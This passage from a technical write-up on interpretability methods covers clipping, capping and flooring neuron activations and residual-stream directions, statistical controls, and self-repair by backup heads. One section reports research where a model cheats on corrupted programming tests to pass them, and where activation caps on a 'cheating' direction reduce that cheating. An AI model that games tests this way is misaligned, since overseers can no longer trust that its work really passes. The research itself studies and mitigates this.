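In Llama and Mistral, removing the negative side of a few neurons almost destroyed performance on this test. On BLiMP, a broader grammar benchmark, accuracy fell by only 1.9 to 5.4 points. The damage in Llama seems fairly specific to grammar, since accuracy on eight other benchmarks fell by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 for the perplexity-matched neurons. The evidence for this specificity is weaker in Qwen, where clipping the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than clipping the matched neurons on both kinds of test.

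These results are good evidence that a closed gate can carry information, even though the SiLU never falls below −0.28. They don't show that the negative side matters more than the positive side, because zeroing positive gate inputs in the same neurons did more damage. Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of negative gate outputs in the top 2% of neurons, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, and concluded that the sign itself is essential. But reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it. It also gives later layers combinations of values that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from spoofing.

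The intervention's effect also depends on the layer. In Llama, it did the most damage in early layers, and applying it to only the first four raised the error on one class of grammatical constructions by 20%. The clip-plus-floor identity does not apply there.

Closed gates can also matter collectively even when no single one does. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) studied why adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream. In ten gated models, 62% to 83% of the gates in the layers they examined were closed at a given token. If a neuron's output weights point along its linear input weights, it adds to the direction it reads when the gate is open, but subtracts a small fraction of that direction when the gate is closed. Summed over thousands of neurons, these subtractions accounted for most or all of the MLP block's tendency to write against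 the previous layer's output.

To test this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine between adjacent layers' contributions went from −0.184 to +0.021, so the cancellation disappeared, and loss rose by 0.165 nats. After the same training with an unchanged activation function, the cosine was −0.170. Flooring these neurons one at a time would probably have almost no measurable effect, because each contributes so little.

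**Limiting the positive side.** SwiGLU is a gated MLP block with a SiLU gate. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) took trained models with 9 million and 30 million parameters and altered the gate's output wherever its input exceeded arsinh(1), or about 0.88. They either capped the output at its threshold value of about 0.62, made it decay smoothly towards zero, or set it to zero. The table gives the average increase in loss over three training seeds.

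| | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Intact loss | 5.727 | 3.554 |
| Capped | +0.032 | +0.122 |
| Smoothly reduced | +0.093 | +0.303 |
| Set to zero | +0.403 | +0.960 |

Capping did the least harm in every case. It has the same form as clipping, min(φ(g), 0.62), and it moves the gate less than removal does. It also preserves the information that the gate reached the threshold. Removal reverses the order, so a gate input of 5 produces a smaller output than one of 0.5.

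The capped region contained 5.0% of gate inputs in the 30M model, but the corresponding activations accounted for 55% of total squared activation. Clipping a neuron on a small share of tokens can therefore affect much of its output. The experiment used the same threshold for every neuron, though, so it does not measure what any particular neuron does above its own mean.

The increases in the table measure how much a model relies on large gate values after it has learned to use them. They don't show that a model needs large gate values. Ge and colleagues trained other models from scratch with a gate whose output falls back to zero for large inputs, and those models' losses were within about 0.12% of the SwiGLU models'.

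### Capping and flooring whole directions

The same operations work on a direction in the residual stream, to which many neurons and attention heads may contribute. If h is the residual stream and v is a unit vector in that direction, the projection p = v · h measures how much of the direction is present. An experimenter can keep p below or above a threshold τ and leave the rest of h unchanged.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this to keep chat models in their usual role. They computed the axis by subtracting the model's average activations while it played other characters from its average when it answered as a normal assistant. Their "activation capping" is

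h′ = h − min(p − τ, 0) · v

This changes the projection from p to max(p, τ), so the method is a floor in the terminology used here. Reversing v would turn it into a cap, just as reversing a gated neuron's weights swaps clipping and flooring.

The researchers tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projection as thresholds, and several ranges of layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving performance. Applying this floor in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona by nearly 60%. Scores on four capability benchmarks did not get worse.

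In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested both operations in one layer of Qwen3.5-27B. Their programming tasks had corrupted tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They capped activations along a direction that separates reasoning about cheating from reasoning that rejects it, and set a floor on activations along another direction, associated with the model citing written rules against cheating. Each result comes from 60 runs.

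| Intervention | Threshold τ | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27% | 75% |
| Cap on cheating direction | 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Cap on cheating direction | −4 | 5% | 77% |
| Cap on cheating direction | −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap on cheating direction | −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Cap on cheating direction | −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Floor on rule-citing direction | 5 | 22% | 82% |
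| Floor on rule-citing direction | 10 | 20% | 78% |
| Floor on rule-citing direction | 16.5 | 10% | 73% |

The cap worked better than the floor, but they acted on different directions, so the comparison does not show that caps are generally better. Adding 8 units of the rule-citing direction at every token reduced cheating to 3%, which shows that this direction could have a larger effect.

Both studies used thresholds chosen to change the model's behaviour without making it less capable. This is sensible for a safeguard, but it makes the size of the effect hard to interpret as a measure of the direction's normal role. In the table, the reduction in cheating ranges from 17 to 27 percentage points for the same direction, depending only on the cap. Clipped mean-ablation takes its threshold from the neuron's average activation, so the experimenter can fix the threshold before seeing any effect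 on the output.

A cap or floor on a direction could also be used as a measurement in the same way, with τ set to the average projection over a chosen reference text. Lu and colleagues' threshold is close to the average for normal assistant answers, but they chose it for its results and applied it in many layers at once. An experimenter could measure the direction's role in one layer by fixing τ in advance and running the cap, the floor and full replacement by τ separately. All three runs are necessary because later attention blocks can make the changes from the cap and the floor interact.

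## Controls, backup neurons and compensation

Removing almost any vector from the residual stream changes the predictions a little. A 5% drop in entropy from clipping a neuron is interesting only if an equally large change elsewhere in the layer would have lowered entropy less.

### Matching the size of the intervention

Most studies use randomly chosen neurons for comparison. They are a weak control for a neuron with unusually large output weights, such as GPT-2's entropy neurons, because clipping such a neuron removes a longer vector from the residual stream. The length of that vector is the size of the intervention:

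s = |a′ − a| · ‖w‖

For clipping, s = max(a − μ, 0) · ‖w‖. The next table compares an invented neuron with four possible controls.

| | Average excess at clipped tokens | Output-weight norm ‖w‖ | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested neuron | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Control A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Control B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Control C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Control D | 8 | 1.5 | 12 |

If the random neurons resemble control A, the tested neuron's intervention is 24 times as large as theirs. Matching on activation alone would select control B, and matching on weight norm alone would select C, but only D's intervention matches the tested neuron's in size.

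We can find matching neurons without ablating any. We record the whole layer's activations on one text, then compute each neuron's mean activation and the root mean square of its s over all tokens. Neurons whose root mean square is within perhaps 20% of the tested neuron's are candidates. They should also exceed their means on a similar share of tokens to the tested neuron, because a long vector at a few tokens can have a different effect from a short one at many.

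A neuron with extreme weights may have no match. In that case we can weaken its clipping until it matches the controls:

a′ = a − t · max(a − μ, 0)

where t is the control's size divided by the tested neuron's. To compare the tested neuron with C, we set t = 3/12 and remove a quarter of its excess. The activation stays between its mean and its original value.

A control can also subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction, but this can change the scale of the logits in the opposite direction from clipping. In the earlier example where clipping multiplied the logits by 1.24, it removed a vector of length 6 from a stream of length 12.5. Subtracting a vector of the same length at right angles to everything already in the stream would lengthen the stream to 13.87 and multiply the logits by 0.90. Real neurons are better controls because clipping them also removes something already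 in the stream.

### The controls in published studies

Stolfo and colleagues used 100 random neurons as a control for the gap between total and direct effects, so differences in the size of the neurons' contributions matter less than they would for total effects alone. They still matter because the random neurons' contributions may have been too small to change the stream's length, which could partly explain why those neurons showed no gap. The box plots of this comparison also omit outliers, so they would not show cases where a random neuron had a large effect.

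The experiment that clipped token frequency neurons on repeated text used ten random neurons as controls. If a tested neuron has a larger effect than all n controls, its rank gives a p-value of 1/(n + 1), the smallest possible with this method. That is about 0.09 for ten controls and just under 0.01 for 100, so ten controls are too few to reach the usual 5% level this way.

The 100 random sets that Tighidet and colleagues drew are a better control because they show how much random sets vary, but they match the entropy neurons only in number. In GPT-2 the entropy neurons have larger output weights than other neurons, which makes a positive result more likely. In Llama-3-8B their output weights are smaller, so the control may be stricter there, unless the entropy neurons' activations move further from the mean. Compared with these sets, the results with mean replacement fell below the usual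 95th-percentile threshold in two of the five models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

*INTRYGUE* compared 30 entropy neurons with 50 random neurons. If all their contributions have the same length and are at right angles, the combined length grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The random group's intervention would then be 29% larger, which would make its near-zero effect more convincing. If instead each entropy neuron's contribution is three times as long as a random neuron's, the entropy group's intervention would be 2.3 times as large as the random group's. Either case is possible because *INTRYGUE* ignored weight norm when selecting neurons. Reporting the length of the summed change, ‖Σ(a′ − a)w‖, for both groups would show which intervention was larger.

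### Choosing neurons and testing them

GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in its last layer. If none of them affected entropy and we tested each at the 5% level, about 154 would still appear statistically significant. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest measured effect would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero on average. Someone who picks the strongest neuron and reports its effect using the same text will therefore exaggerate that effect.

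The remedy is to choose neurons on one text and measure them on another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with attention heads in eight models, using 32 sequences to find the heads to ablate, 16 others to rank the remaining heads, and 64 more to measure the result. A clipping study should also fix the reference mean and any token groups before using the test text.

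Choosing candidates from the weights alone, for example by LogitVar and null-space share, also avoids selecting and testing neurons on the same text, and it reduces the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 3,072 neurons the threshold is 0.000016, which no rank among 100 controls can reach. For six neurons it is 0.0083, which 119 controls are enough to reach.

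A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/n, and accepts the first k results. With q = 0.05, about one accepted result in twenty may be false. This suits a search for candidates, while Bonferroni's correction is safer for a claim about one particular neuron.

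### Error bars over sequences

Tokens from the same passage share a topic and a style, and a neuron that fires at one of them often fires at its neighbours. Treating them as independent makes error bars too narrow. If each sequence has m tokens and r is the average correlation between the effects at two tokens of the same sequence, the true standard error is larger by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

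With 256 tokens per sequence and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same sequence, the standard error is 3.7 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. A sample of 100 such sequences contains 25,600 tokens but gives about as much precision as 1,860 independent ones.

To avoid this, we average the effect within each sequence and treat the sequence averages as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sequences. When comparing a neuron with a control, we first subtract the control's effect from the neuron's within each sequence, which removes variation they share.

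This gives every sequence equal weight, even one with a single clipped token. To estimate the average effect per clipped token, it is better to resample whole sequences with replacement, recompute the average each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. Gong and colleagues resampled whole prompts in this way. They point out that such intervals cover variation between prompts in one model but not variation between models. Where their prompts came from a few templates, they resampled the templates too, because sentences built from the same template are not independent.

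### Effects that do not add

We can't infer the effect of clipping neurons together from clipping them one at a time. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 without two neurons, and each adds a vector of length 5 in directions that the unembedding maps to zero. The next table shows how the logits change when we remove one or both of these vectors.

| Directions of the two contributions | Length with both | Logits after removing one | Logits after removing both | Product of the two single effects |
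|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 14.14 | × 1.265 | × 1.414 | × 1.600 |
| At right angles | 12.25 | × 1.095 | × 1.225 | × 1.200 |
| Opposite | 10.00 | × 0.894 | × 1.000 | × 0.800 |

If the two neurons' effects were independent, removing both would multiply the logits by the product in the last column. When their contributions point the same way, the joint effect is much smaller than that, because removing the first neuron takes away most of the extra length. When the contributions are at right angles, the joint effect is slightly larger than it would be under independence. When they point in opposite directions, removing both neurons leaves the logits unchanged, even though each appears to make the model more confident.

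We therefore can't add up the effects of single neurons to find how much of a model's confidence a group controls. Finding the joint effect of two final-layer neurons takes little compute, because we only need to subtract both vectors from the saved residual stream and recompute the final normalisation and the unembedding. Six entropy neurons form only 15 pairs, so an experimenter can check them all.

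### Compensation by later layers

After a component is ablated, later layers receive a different input and may restore part of what it contributed, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text. The rest of the model generally restored only part of a head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

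Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that compensate when an attention head is removed. First, the scale of the final LayerNorm changes because the head's contribution is missing. Second, in anti-erasure, small sets of neurons that normally write against the head's contribution do so less.

Anti-erasure can make an ablation understate a neuron's direct contribution. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron always subtracts 30% of whatever the early one adds. Ablating the early neuron lowers the logit by only 1.4, because the later neuron no longer subtracts 0.6. The 1.4 is the early neuron's correct total effect. The later neuron's role does not change, since it follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

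### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair generally works this way. The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

Let a be the core neuron's activation on one statement and aₚ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + aₚ)/2, and their contrast is Δ = aₚ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

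λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own activation, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes the partner's activation. Zero-ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which depends on the pair. Mean-ablation gives doses that average about 0 if the reference text contains as many true statements as false ones, but individual pairs with a small contrast reached doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value.

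The researchers then examined neurons and other fixed directions that could receive the core's signal. They measured each direction's contribution E by replacing its activation with the value from the partner statement and recording how much the lead of the right answer fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right answer as the core's signal weakens. One with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

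Of 81 directions, 68 followed the law, meaning that their slopes were reliably different from zero at a false discovery rate of 0.05. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity comes from a separate check, in which lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Other smooth curves might have predicted them equally well, and the responses levelled off beyond −1.

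If the law is right, the counterweights already opposed the core in the intact model, and ablation only releases them. The main evidence comes from a single true/false task, measured at one answer token. The researchers also chose the directions because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In a smaller check on GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of ten heads followed the law. None of this rules out components that become active only after an ablation.

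**Where clipping falls on the scale.** Substituting min(a, μ) for v gives

λ = 1 − 2 · max(a − μ, 0) / (a − aₚ)

The next table works this out for a reference mean of 2.

| Activation a | Partner's activation aₚ | Clipped activation | Dose from clipping | Dose from full mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | −3.67 | −3.67 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

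Clipping leaves the dose at 1 when the activation is at or below the mean μ, and gives the same dose as full mean-ablation when the activation is above it. If μ lies between the two activations, the dose stays between −1 and 1. If both activations exceed μ, as in the last two rows, the dose falls outside the range where the straight line holds. This can easily happen when μ is computed from web text, because a neuron that responds to the task may fire strongly on both statements.

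Clipping also treats the two statements unequally, whereas the fitted lines come from experiments in which the partner received the mirror-image dose. The paper's appendix extends the analysis to unequal doses by using their average. For the pair with activations 9 and 1, the average is (−0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.125. This equals the share of the contrast that survives, since clipping turns 9 and 1 into 2 and 1, reducing the difference from eight to one. If the extension holds for clipping, a counterweight with γ = −2 would contribute own − 2 in the intact model, own − 0.25 after clipping, and own after full mean-ablation, so clipping would release seven eighths of what full mean-ablation releases. The calculation needs a matched partner for every prompt, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary web text.

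### Finding backups by ablating twice

In the name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small contribute heavily to writing the correct name to the output. Earlier research had also identified eight backup heads. Gong and colleagues ablated these heads and measured how far the correct name's lead over the other name fell from its original 2.57 logits.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the effects of ablating each alone | Effect of ablating all together |
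|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group can largely compensate for the loss of the other, so ablating only one makes both look unimportant. Conditional co-ablation therefore measures the effect of every other head twice, once with the main heads intact and once with them ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. The effect size is the variance of the logit changes under the intact model's probabilities, averaged over prompts, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

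The next table gives the AUROC for separating the eight known backups from the other heads under four replacement rules. Gaussian replacement draws random values with the same mean and standard deviation as the original activations.

| Replacement | Ranking by single ablation | Ranking by conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled | 0.691 | 0.961 |
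| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage is large under every rule. Measuring effects only after ablating the main heads gave 0.758 with zero replacement, so much of the advantage comes from comparing the two states. The ranking is still imperfect, since only four of its top eight heads were known backups.

Gong and colleagues also used a stricter control than random heads, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the model. Ablating these sets gave an average AUROC of about 0.40 on new prompts, so a disturbance of similar severity does not expose the backups. Holding the LayerNorm scales fixed raised the original score from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the result.

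Ranking heads by how strongly their output sizes correlate with those of the main heads, which requires no ablation, came close with a score of 0.93. But ablating the top eight heads from this ranking together with the main heads reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups less well than using the co-ablation selection did. The ranking picked out heads that are active together, and some of them had a different role.

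The results fit the dose account better than the word "backup" suggests. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 logits to the correct name's lead in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the main heads in steps of 25%, the average effect of ablating a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, as expected if the response is linear, with no sign of a threshold at which the backups switch on.

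Conditional co-ablation requires the experimenter to know the main components first, and backups are known only for this one task in GPT-2 Small. Across four kinds of heads, the rank correlation between how much a head's effect grew and how much repair it carried averaged 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). The main experiments used attention heads, but the same comparison is possible for neurons. We can clip a neuron in an earlier layer, then clip each later neuron in turn and compare its effect with its effect when the first neuron is intact.

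### Last-layer neurons

The neurons in the last MLP block do not receive one another's output, and no block follows. On a fixed text, anti-erasure, counterweights and backup neurons therefore cannot change the result of clipping a neuron in that block.

The final normalisation can still compensate for the removal of a last-layer neuron. Suppose the correct token leads its closest rival by 3.5 logits, of which the neuron contributes 0.5 and the rest of the stream contributes 3. If removing the neuron's vector reduces the stream's length from 12.5 to 10, the normalisation scales the remaining 3 logits up to 3.75, so the lead grows even though the neuron supported the correct token. With the normalisation scale held fixed, the lead falls to 3, and the drop of 0.5 is the neuron's direct contribution. For an entropy neuron, however, the rescaling is part of the effect we want to measure.

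Other last-layer neurons can also affect the result without responding to the ablation, because their effects on the residual stream's length are not additive. Joint clipping is therefore still worthwhile.

Compensation by later layers is a concern again when we study what makes a last-layer neuron fire. In the experiments on neuron 11.2378, for example, disabling induction heads only one at a time would have made L5H5 and L6H9 seem almost irrelevant.
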